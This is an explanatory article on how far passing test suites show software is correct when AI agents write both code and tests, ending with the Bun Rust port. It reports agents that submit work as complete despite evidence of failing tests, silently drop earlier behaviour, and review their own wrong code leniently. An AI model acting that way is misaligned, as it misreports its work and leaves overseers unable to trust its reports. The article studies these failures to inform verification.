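# Whether passing tests still show that software is correct when AI agents write most of the code

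## What a test suite checks and how people used it to control software

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the output it should produce. Programmers automated much of this work long ago by writing each check as a small program called a test. They store a project's tests beside its code in a test suite, which a computer can rerun after every change. When every test passes, many teams assume the software works and release it.

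That habit developed when people wrote both the code and the tests. Since early 2025, coding agents have taken over much of that writing. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Whether a passing suite is still as good a reason to trust the software depends on what a pass established in the first place, which a very small program can show.

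### One function and two tests

Suppose an online shop charges 5 dollars for delivery, and delivers free on orders of 50 dollars or more. Order totals are whole dollars. In the programming language Python the rule takes four lines, and two tests go with it:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order():
    assert delivery_fee(80) == 0

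def test_small_order():
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 5
```

The word `assert` makes a test fail if the statement after it is false. The values 0 and 5 in the tests are the oracle, the general name for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. Here somebody worked out both values from the shop's rule and typed them in.

If someone changes `>=` to `>`, the shop charges 5 dollars to deliver an order of exactly 50 dollars, which breaks its promise to that customer. Programmers call this a regression, meaning that a change has broken behaviour that used to be right. Both tests still pass because neither checks an order of exactly 50 dollars.

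In a team, the programmer makes such a change in a copy of the code, and a tool works out the diff, which is the set of lines added and removed (here, one of each). The programmer then submits the diff as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code. A colleague reads it, and continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs its tests on every proposed change, reports a pass or a failure. *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020), from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes a pull request that a teammate has already approved. The author waits for CI, and fifteen minutes later a test unrelated to the change fails, though it passes on the author's own machine. Because of "flaky" tests like this one, a failure, like a pass, is only evidence and not proof. Larger organisations run tests at more than one point. Google runs some before a programmer submits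 code, to save time, and a fuller set afterwards, according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (2025).

GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* points out that continuous integration (CI) handles only questions that a fixed rule can settle, such as whether a test passes or a build succeeds. A fixed rule can't settle whether a shop promised free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more, or only on orders above 50, so somebody has to answer that question before anyone can write the test.

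A coding agent also uses these tests while it works. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop inside such an agent. A surrounding program sends the task to the model, and the model replies with requests to open files, edit them or run commands. The program carries out these requests, sometimes after asking the user's permission, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. An agent adding a feature might explore the code, edit until it compiles, and then keep editing until the tests pass. If the project has no tests, the user may ask the agent to write those as well. Some developers let the agent act without asking permission, including, according to Robbes and colleagues, careful developers who rely on an extensive test suite and a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. The agent thus uses the test results to decide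 when to stop, and people then use the same results as evidence that the work is good. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), which analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, uses passing tests as one sign that a session succeeded.

### What a pass leaves open

A specification states what software should do. A test suite is a partial specification because it covers only the inputs that somebody chose. A program can do anything on other inputs and still pass. For example, a function that returned 0 for a total of 80 and 5 for every other total would pass both tests above.

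*Software Entropy* (Fotinós and Cabral, 2026) measures how much a test suite leaves undecided. It counts the valid programs up to a given length that pass every test, calls that number W, and defines S = log W. Each test that rules out a remaining program lowers S, which reaches zero only when a single program is left. We can do a similar count for the delivery fee, using behaviours instead of program texts. If totals run from 0 to 999 and the fee is always 0 or 5, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible functions. Each test on a new total halves that number, so the two tests leave 2<sup>998</sup>.

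Testing has still worked tolerably well for decades because programmers do not pick programs at random. Nearly all of those 2<sup>998</sup> functions are absurd, and a person who has understood the rule will write either the right one or one of a few near misses. Fotinós and Cabral allow for this by treating S as only an upper bound. It assumes that all passing programs are equally likely, while the true uncertainty depends on which programs programmers tend to write. Nobody can observe that distribution directly, but teams learned from experience what sort of mistakes people make and which tests catch them. That experience may not apply to code written by AI agents.

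Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Tiny programs are an exception. If a program accepts only a thousand possible order totals, a computer can try them all in an instant. But a function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

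Testing even the thousand totals requires knowing the right answer for each. The difficulty of determining the correct output for a given input is called the oracle problem. A person can work out a delivery fee from the rule, but for a weather model or a route planner, often nobody knows the right answer in advance. Testers may instead compare the program with an earlier version or a rival product, or check a relation between outputs. For example, sin x should equal sin (π − x), and a larger order should never cost more to deliver than a smaller one. Each of these substitutes can miss faults. The faulty function with `>` satisfies the relation about larger orders. And a tester who ran that function at 50 dollars and copied down the result would get a test that passes the faulty code and fails the correct code.

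### Coverage and mutation score

A suite can be weak without anyone noticing, so programmers measure it, most commonly by coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. The two tests for the delivery fee execute every line of the function, one reaching `return 0` and the other `return 5`, so coverage is 100%. Coverage in real projects varies a good deal. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026, summarised in *Testing with Coding Agents* by Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that existing tests executed 61.5% of the newly added lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects.

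Low coverage is informative, because a test cannot catch a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage tells much less, since executing a line is not the same as checking its result. Mutation testing goes after the checking. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on every copy. These copies are mutants. If some test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and if all tests pass, the mutant has survived. Some alterations make no difference to behaviour, and these equivalent mutants do not count:

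$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Six mutants of the delivery function show how this works. The last column adds a third test, which checks that the fee is 0 for an order of exactly 50 dollars.

| Change to the function | Two tests, checks removed | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | survives | killed |
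| `50` becomes `60` | survives | survives | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | survives | killed | killed |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 49` | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |
| **Mutation score** | **0 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

"Checks removed" means the tests still call `delivery_fee(80)` and `delivery_fee(20)` but no longer compare the results with anything. Coverage is still 100%, but the mutation score is zero because these tests fail only if the code crashes.

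Tests with a perfect score can still miss faults. If the tool had also tried changing `50` to `40`, that mutant would have survived all three tests, because none of them tries a total between 40 and 49. The score depends on which faults the tool makes and on recognising the equivalent mutants, which no program can do in every case. Fotinós and Cabral cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. In practice, somebody has to examine the surviving mutants and judge which are equivalent.

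### Three conditions that made a pass worth something

How strongly a pass indicates that code is correct depends on how often wrong code passes. Let r be the share of changes that are right and w the share of wrong changes that pass, and suppose that right changes always pass. Then the chance that a passing change is right is r / (r + (1 − r)w). With an invented figure of r = 0.8, a pass raises that chance from 80% to about 94% if a quarter of the wrong changes pass. The chance rises only to about 84% if three quarters pass, and stays at 80% if they all do.

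People kept w low by meeting three conditions, usually without stating them: the tests came from a source independent of the code, they were strong enough to fail when the code behaved wrongly, and people knew about and approved any changes to them. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Independence means that a mistake in the code does not bring the same mistake into the tests. An independent test can come from a tester who reads the shop's rule afresh, a customer's complaint, or a colleague who wrote the test years ago. Suppose one programmer misreads "50 dollars or more" as "more than 50 dollars", writes `>`, and adds tests that expect a fee of 5 at 50 dollars and 0 at 51. This suite is strong, since it kills every mutant that moves the threshold, and a reviewer may have approved it. But the shop still overcharges for orders of exactly 50 dollars, and the suite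 will fail when another programmer corrects the code. People who test their own code have always run this risk, and a model that writes both the code and the tests runs it too.

Tests can lack strength even when nothing else is wrong with them. The original pair would let `>` through even if the shop's owner had dictated both tests and nobody had changed them since. People were never thorough about strength. Every bug that reaches users reveals a gap in the suite, and the natural response is to add a test when fixing the bug. But Levin and Yehudai studied 61 open-source Java projects in 2017 and, as Milanese and colleagues report, found that in half of them fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing changes touched the tests.

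People can lose control over changes to the tests even when the tests are independent and strong. Suppose the suite includes the check at exactly 50 dollars. A programmer breaks the threshold, sees that check fail, and changes its expected value from 0 to 5 in the same diff. CI reports a pass. Only a person who reads the diff and remembers the rule will object, and this takes judgement because many such edits are legitimate. In a 2012 study of six Java programs, Pinto and colleagues found that developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

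Tests can also stop running without anyone editing them, and then they can't fail. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recounts a 10pm message saying that roughly 44 tests on a new service were not running. They had disappeared that morning, when a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) was enabled.

### How much of the writing agents now do

Agents often leave traces in a project, such as instruction files or a line naming the agent as co-author of a change, and researchers count these to estimate how many projects use agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 active projects used agents by 21 February 2026. The lower figure counts projects with visible traces,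 and the higher one also allows for agents that leave none, since users can turn the traces off. When the group repeated the analysis in April on nearly the same projects, the range had risen to 26.46% to 32.89%. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 71.83% to 76.15% among 12,794 projects begun after late August 2025. Many of these new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, so this range probably overstates the trend elsewhere.

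A trace shows only that somebody used an agent, perhaps once. Pull requests are a better measure of how much work agents do. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which uses GitHub's own figures, reports that agents first drafted more than 40% of the pull requests opened on the site in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Developers' own estimates are similar. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the programming-tool maker JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and that they wrote about 38% with some AI help and about 27% entirely by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) About 22% said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code.

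At the AI companies the share is higher. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The Decoder reports that Claude's share of the code going into production was in the low single digits before February 2025. The filing also puts the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, but it does not define a "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human editing. Anthropic had given a multiple of eight for the second quarter, so either output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a few months or the company changed how it counts.

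Agents already write most of the code at some companies and for a sizeable minority of developers, but not quite yet across the profession as a whole. They also write tests. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, from the same 391 Java projects. Within a project, and for changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request touched test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. Agents' pull requests added tests more often than people's did, and altered or deleted existing tests less often. Adding a test is largely self-contained, whereas altering one requires understanding what it was meant to check.

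Some developers have the agent write tests before code. In February 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Catherine Wu of Anthropic as saying that her team often asked Claude to write the tests first and then work on the code against them. This order prevents anyone from copying the expected values from the finished program's output, but the same model still interprets the request for both the tests and the code.

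## What a pass means when the same model writes the code and the tests

When one model writes both the code and the tests, it may copy the tests' expected values from its finished code, or misread the request the same way both times. In either case, the tests are no longer an independent check on the code. In 2026, researchers tried versions of three precautions: writing the tests first, writing them in a separate conversation, and having a different model write them. Each helps less than one might hope.

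### How one misreading gets into both

Suppose the online shop introduces discounts. The owner asks an agent to subtract the discount and to keep delivery free on orders of 50 dollars or more. The owner is thinking of what the customer pays after the discount. The agent takes "orders of 50 dollars or more" to mean the price of the goods before it, and writes:

```python
def amount_due(basket, discount):
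    return basket - discount + delivery_fee(basket)

def test_discount_keeps_free_delivery():
    assert amount_due(55, 10) == 45
```

A customer with 55 dollars of goods and a 10-dollar discount pays 45 dollars for the goods. Under the owner's rule, that is too little for free delivery, so a 5-dollar delivery fee should bring the bill to 50 dollars. The function returns 45 and the test checks for 45, so CI passes.

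The agent could have got the 45 by running the function and copying the result. But it would also get 45 by working out the sum from the request, because it reads the request the same way when it writes the test as when it writes the code. Writing the test first would therefore have produced the same test.

The usual measures of a test suite don't reveal this error. Coverage is 100%. If a mutation tool replaced `delivery_fee(basket)` with `delivery_fee(basket - discount)`, it would produce the program the owner wanted. The test would then fail, and the tool would count a killed mutant in the suite's favour.

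An agent can also overlook a case. If it never considers a discount that takes an order below 50 dollars, it may handle that case wrongly and write no test for it.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, traced an example in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. In one request, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function, in this case to register it as a command. Each worked on its own. In a fresh conversation, the model was then asked to let programmers stack all three on one function. It saw in the project's history that the decorators were only one commit old and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered anything when used alone. Then it tested the stacked form, saw all 41 application tests pass, and submitted the work as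 complete. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed. Because the model had decided that the old behaviour didn't matter, it neither kept that behaviour nor tested for it.

### The arithmetic of a pass

With r for the share of right changes and w for the share of wrong changes that pass, as before, the chance that a passing change is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-r)\,w}{r + (1-r)\,w}$$

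If 200 of 1,000 changes are wrong, tests that catch 80% of the wrong ones stop 160 and let 40 through, along with the 800 right ones. So 40 of the 840 passing changes are wrong, or 4.8%. Tests that catch only 14% let 172 wrong changes through, so 17.7% of the passing changes are wrong. The chance of error was 20% before testing, so passing these weaker tests is very little evidence that a change is correct.

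| Share of wrong changes that the tests catch | Wrong changes that pass | All changes that pass | Chance that a passing change is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |
| 25% | 150 | 950 | 15.8% |
| 14% | 172 | 972 | 17.7% |
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

The 20% error rate and the 80% catch rate are only illustrations. The 14% and the 25% come from an experiment on AI-written tests.

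The same arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose a team adds a second suite that also catches 80% of wrong changes. If the two suites miss faults independently, only 4% of wrong changes get past both, and the chance that a change passing both is wrong falls to about 1%. If the second suite misses exactly the same faults as the first, the chance stays at 4.8%.

### Tests written after faulty code

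The 14% comes from *On the risk of coding before testing*, in which Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's faulty code worsens the tests it writes next. They took short Python tasks from three standard collections and had five models write ten solutions to each. They selected solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers, dropped those that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. They then placed the faulty program in a conversation as the model's own answer and asked the same model for tests. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

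When models wrote tests with the code in the conversation, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the same models wrote tests in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description, the tests detected 25%. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

In another condition of the experiment, the researchers started a new conversation but gave the model the faulty code along with the description. Detection fell by 13.2 points on average compared with the description alone, and was only 1.9 points better than with the code alone. So a new conversation doesn't help much if the tester still sees the code. The models then mostly tested what the code did and made little use of the description.

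Prompting the models to take more care did not fix this problem. The researchers had them summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and revise their own tests. All three methods detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but found fewer faults. Average line coverage was above 95% both for the tests that caught 14% of the faults and for those that caught 25%, so a team watching coverage would not have noticed the difference.

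The 14% applies to faults that the researchers selected for being hard to expose, so a suite will catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes, many of which are obvious. The tasks were single functions, not large projects. The models were small or older ones: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Meta and OpenAI have since replaced theirs. The gap between the two conditions is better evidence than either percentage, because every model tested the same faulty programs in both.

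*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) used the same five models and examined where such tests go wrong. To catch a fault, a test needs an input that makes the program misbehave and the correct expected output for that input. The researchers counted the two separately. They generated 233,300 programs, some from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions. They found 73,785 faulty ones and narrowed these to 6,066 hard faults. Then they drew small suites from a pool of AI-written tests, each chosen to match the whole pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

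On average, these suites contained an input that exposed the fault in 32% to 39% of cases, but they detected it in only 1% to 2%. The gap was clearest for GPT-5-mini, whose suites exposed 77% of the faults on one collection of tasks and detected 1%. When the tests triggered the wrong behaviour, they almost never flagged it as an error. The researchers computed coverage and mutation score on the faulty program, so a suite that scores well checks in some detail for the behaviour of a wrong program.

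The researchers then tried to repair the expected values. They took the tests whose inputs exposed a fault, removed the assertions, hid the code and had the models write new assertions from the description. GPT-5-mini again did best, with its detection rate rising from 1% to 28.6%. The average gain was about 6.6 percentage points. The trial was generous because someone had already picked out the inputs that mattered by comparing the faulty program with a correct one, which a team at work doesn't have. Oddly, only the suites chosen by mutation score improved, while those chosen by coverage had the same detection rates as before, to the third decimal. The paper explains that only the assertions changed, but changed assertions ought to affect those suites too. The 28.6% is therefore best taken as a rough upper figure for these models on these faults.

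### Tests written from the request alone

Hiding the code stops a model from copying the code's output into the tests. The model still has to understand the request, think of the cases that matter and work out the right answer for each. Two studies measured how well stronger models do this.

Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone, eight suites for each task. They ran every suite on the correct program that human developers had written and on incorrect programs that the same model had written for the same request. The last column of this table uses the 20% error rate from above but also accounts for correct programs that fail.

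| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program | Projects with a wrong program to test | Chance that a passing change is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 | 9% |

Many of these suites rejected correct programs, which changes the arithmetic. If s is the share of right changes that pass, then s multiplies r in the formula:

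$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-r)\,w}{r\,s + (1-r)\,w}$$

A pass is evidence of correctness only if s, the pass rate on correct programs, is larger than w, the pass rate on wrong ones. Fable 5's suites passed 56% of the time on correct programs and 87% of the time on wrong ones. At those rates, a pass would raise the chance of error from 20% to 28%. GLM-5.2's suites failed 83.5% of wrong programs, but they also failed most correct ones.

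The samples are too small to rank the models. For GPT-5.6, the 95% interval for the share of wrong programs caught runs from 23% to 78%, so its figure in the last column could be anywhere from 15% to 39%. The wrong programs also come only from projects where the model had made a mistake, which are probably the harder projects. The low pass rates on correct programs are based on more data. Newer versions have since replaced Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2.

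When a test suite fails on correct code, an agent working in a loop has to change something. It either breaks the code to make the tests pass or changes the tests to match the code. In the second case, the tests again copy the code's behavior, which writing them first should have prevented.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested the same skill on a much larger scale. The researchers prepared a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, for each of 165 open-source command-line applications. They also made an average of 74 mutants per application, each of which breaks one requirement in the specification, unlike the mechanical alterations in ordinary mutation testing. Agents had to write a complete test suite from the specification without seeing any code. In a separate run, the same agents built the application from the same specification.

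| Model | Mutants its tests killed | Its tests that were valid | Reference tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

A valid test is one that passes on the original application. The high figures in that column are compatible with the low pass rates that Cuadron and Gupta found, because Egashira and colleagues count single tests, while Cuadron and Gupta count whole suites, which fail if any one test fails. If each test has a 96% chance of being valid, independently of the rest, a suite of 20 tests has only a 44% chance of containing no invalid tests.

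The agents understood the specifications well, and the best of them built programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Yet their test suites missed about half of the broken requirements. To check whether unclear specifications were to blame, the researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original application while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Access to the correct answers helped so little because the suites checked too few of the application's behaviors.

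The missed cases are ordinary. One application, the code-search tool ast-grep, has a command that accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one file and missed it. Another mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the right commands, so the wrong script passed.

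If real mistakes resembled these mutants, a pass on Opus 5's suite would cut the illustrative 20% chance of error to about 10%. That is lower than the 17.7% for tests written after the code, though the two figures come from different models and different kinds of fault. Real mistakes may well be easier to catch, because the researchers refined the mutants until, in 73% of cases, exactly one test in the reference suite caught them. But few teams write specifications as thorough as the researchers' were. On 30 applications with substantial documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the researchers' specifications and 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documents. Raising the same model's reasoning setting from low to the highest the researchers tried increased the share it caught from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost. Anthropic has since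 replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI and Google also have newer models than the ones in the table, so current agents may do better.

It is still worth writing tests before the code, or in a conversation that never includes the code. This takes little effort and removes the most direct way for a mistake to spread from the code to the tests. But it doesn't help if the model misreads a requirement every time or always overlooks a case.

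### Tests from a different author

A different author might read the request differently. Engineers applied this idea to human programmers long before AI models. In the 1970s and 1980s, designers of safety-critical systems proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote on their outputs. The scheme works very well if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption.

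Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities, working without consulting each other, write a program from the same specification to decide whether a missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. They ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. These shared failures occurred because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

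AI models show the same pattern more strongly. A second model is most likely to be wrong where the first one was. Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives 20 requests in a row, each in a fresh conversation, and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests taken from the developers' own work grade every step, and the agent never sees the results. The researchers ran ten models from four companies on 280 such chains. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated. Difficulty explains much of this, as it did with the students. The hidden tests explain some of it too, since every model will fail a test that requires something the specification never mentions. An AI judge that re-ran the doubtful cases attributed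 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to the hidden tests.

In the most direct test of combining tests from different models, Egashira and colleagues pooled the suites written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from three different companies. Opus 5's suites alone killed 54% of the mutants, and the three models' suites together killed 59%. If the suites had missed mutants independently of one another, at roughly the rates in the table above, together they would have killed about 82%.

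A tester from another family does help with one problem, a model's leniency towards its own work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 finished programs, half of them wrong. The reviewers did not know who had written each program, and they could write and run tests before deciding. The three GPT models accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37% to 52% of the wrong programs by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of the others'. Reviewing unlabelled programs in a fresh conversation was evidently not enough to make the models impartial. Something in how a model reads a request or judges a solution stays the same from one conversation to the next.

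Yet choosing a stricter reviewer mostly meant rejecting more correct programs in exchange for accepting fewer wrong ones. The stricter GPT models rejected 45% to 61% of the correct programs that other models had written. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted nearly all the correct programs, but also at least 77% of the wrong ones. The researchers paired each wrong program with a correct one by the same author, and the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, judged both programs correctly in 18.8% of pairs. When reviewers wrote tests, at best 12.8% of their suites passed the correct program and failed the wrong one.

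Some teams tell a second agent to attack the work, not just review it, as the developers of the JavaScript runtime Bun did. The reviewers in this experiment weren't told to do that, and they saw only one program at a time. A tester agent with its own access to the customer's wishes, or to an older version of the program, might do much better than these figures suggest, because it would have information that the coder lacked. Splitting the work between two agents that read the same request adds no information about what the customer wants.

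### What an agent's own tests are still good for

Self-written tests are still useful. The 14% figure refers to hard faults that survived a selection, whereas most of the errors an agent makes while working are crude, such as a misspelt name or a crash on the first input. Any test that runs the code will catch those. In a sample of 300 successful submissions from earlier runs of the benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta found that the agent had seen a test fail along the way in 62% of cases. Some of those failures were probably old and unrelated to the task, but others must have come from mistakes that the agent then corrected.

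By the time an agent submits its code, however, its tests have given nearly all the help they can. The agents in the benchmark ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. This comparison can't show how many errors the tests caught earlier in the work, since almost all the agents ran tests. But it does mean that a person who sees an agent's report that its tests pass learns almost nothing about that submission except that the agent considers it finished. Agents also sometimes submitted code despite having evidence of a problem. In at least 43 of 300 sampled failures, the agent's own output had named a test that the submission later failed in grading.

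A February 2026 study, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined agents fixing reported bugs in well-known open-source projects. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, wrote almost no new tests while working and fixed about as many bugs as the leading agents that wrote many. This weakens the assumption that an agent that writes many tests does better work. But the projects already had large test suites that GPT-5.2 could run, and each bug report described the fault. An agent building something new has neither, so its own tests may matter more.

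Self-written tests can also catch later breakages, which these detection rates don't measure. A test that records what the code does will fail when a later change alters that behaviour, so if the behaviour was right, the test protects it. Agents need this protection because they often break their own earlier work. In 44% of first failures across the benchmark's first attempts, the agent broke something that had worked before, and in most of those cases the agent had built it a few requests earlier. When the researchers left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project for the agent to run, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the two models with clean data. Part of that gain came from names and conventions the agents could pick up from the tests. An agent's own tests should offer some of the same protection, but tests that encode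 a misreading of the request will also fail when a later change corrects it.

Above all, the agents lacked an outside check on whether their code worked. In a further experiment, whenever the hidden tests failed, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that verification had failed and asked for a repair, without giving any hint about the fault. With this message, the models repaired between 28% and 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with between 8% and 30% without it. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. The repairs also broke some things that had worked. In an earlier version of the experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the researchers also named the failing tests, and the share of failed requests repaired in one round rose from about 30% to about 46%. In many cases, then, the agent was able to write the right code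 but had stopped because its own tests passed.

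## How an existing test suite checked the million-line Bun rewrite

The agents in those experiments had no reliable check from outside their own work. In May 2026, the developers of Bun had an existing test suite, which gave them the confidence to merge more code than anyone could have read in the time. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript (JavaScript with type annotations) outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for browsers and runs tests. Over 11 days, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The resulting diff added 1,009,272 lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) gives the test suite, which has a million assertions, as a main reason for trusting the result.

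The port is the strongest case so far for relying on tests when people have not read most of the code, but it comes from an interested party. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. Most of the figures about the port come from Sumner, who works at Anthropic. But Bun is open source, so anyone can inspect its code and history.

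### Why one suite could test both versions

Many tests call a program's internal functions, so they have to be in the same language as the program. If Bun's tests had been like that, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in both places. But Bun's tests are TypeScript programs, and Bun's job is to run TypeScript programs. A typical one might look like this:

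```ts
test("TOML parser reads a number", () => {
  expect(Bun.TOML.parse("a = 1").a).toBe(1);
});
```

The test checks that Bun reads the number 1 from a single line of TOML, a format for configuration files. It doesn't depend on whether the parser is written in Zig or Rust, so to test the port, the team only had to replace the Zig version of Bun with the Rust version and run the same files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged "conformance-suites"*, points out that Bun's tests could therefore act as a conformance suite, a set of tests that checks whether different implementations of the same standard behave alike.

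On Debian Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, and a full run makes 1,386,826 assertions, or about 23 per test. On Windows, it contains 57,337 tests and makes about a million assertions.

Bun includes its own test runner and the `expect` function that compares values, so the agents were also porting the tool that would test their work. This was risky because a mistranslated `expect` that accepted everything would have made every test pass. Before merging, Sumner checked by hand that CI was running the tests and not skipping them. At first 972 test files failed in CI, which showed that the new test runner could report failures.

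Agents had probably written some of these tests, but nobody seems to have published a count. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Sumner as saying in August 2026 that six months earlier most of Bun's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude. That was about three months before the port, and many of those pull requests presumably included tests. Other tests came from outside the project. Bun is meant to be a drop-in replacement for Node.js, the standard program for running JavaScript outside a browser, so the team runs Node's own tests on it. A chart in *Bun 1.4*, by Sumner and colleagues (2026), shows that Bun passed 1,450 Node test files by version 1.2.0, which came out in January 2025, before Claude Code existed.

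Who wrote the tests also matters less here. A test that Claude wrote in February 2026 ran against the Zig program, so its expected values could not have come from bugs in the Rust code, which did not exist yet. Claude could still have overlooked the same case both when writing the test and when translating the code.

### Eleven days from Zig to Rust

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the Rust code as close to the Zig code as possible, leaving improvements for later. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conclusions into a porting guide. Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI* describes the guide as a 600-line file with rules such as keeping the old program's callbacks and not using Rust's own system for asynchronous code. A second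 file recorded how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust's compiler checks and Zig's does not.

As a trial, the agents translated three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one Claude wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. Within about two minutes of the start of the full run, agents sharing one copy of the project were running commands that set aside or wiped out each other's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the program worked yet.

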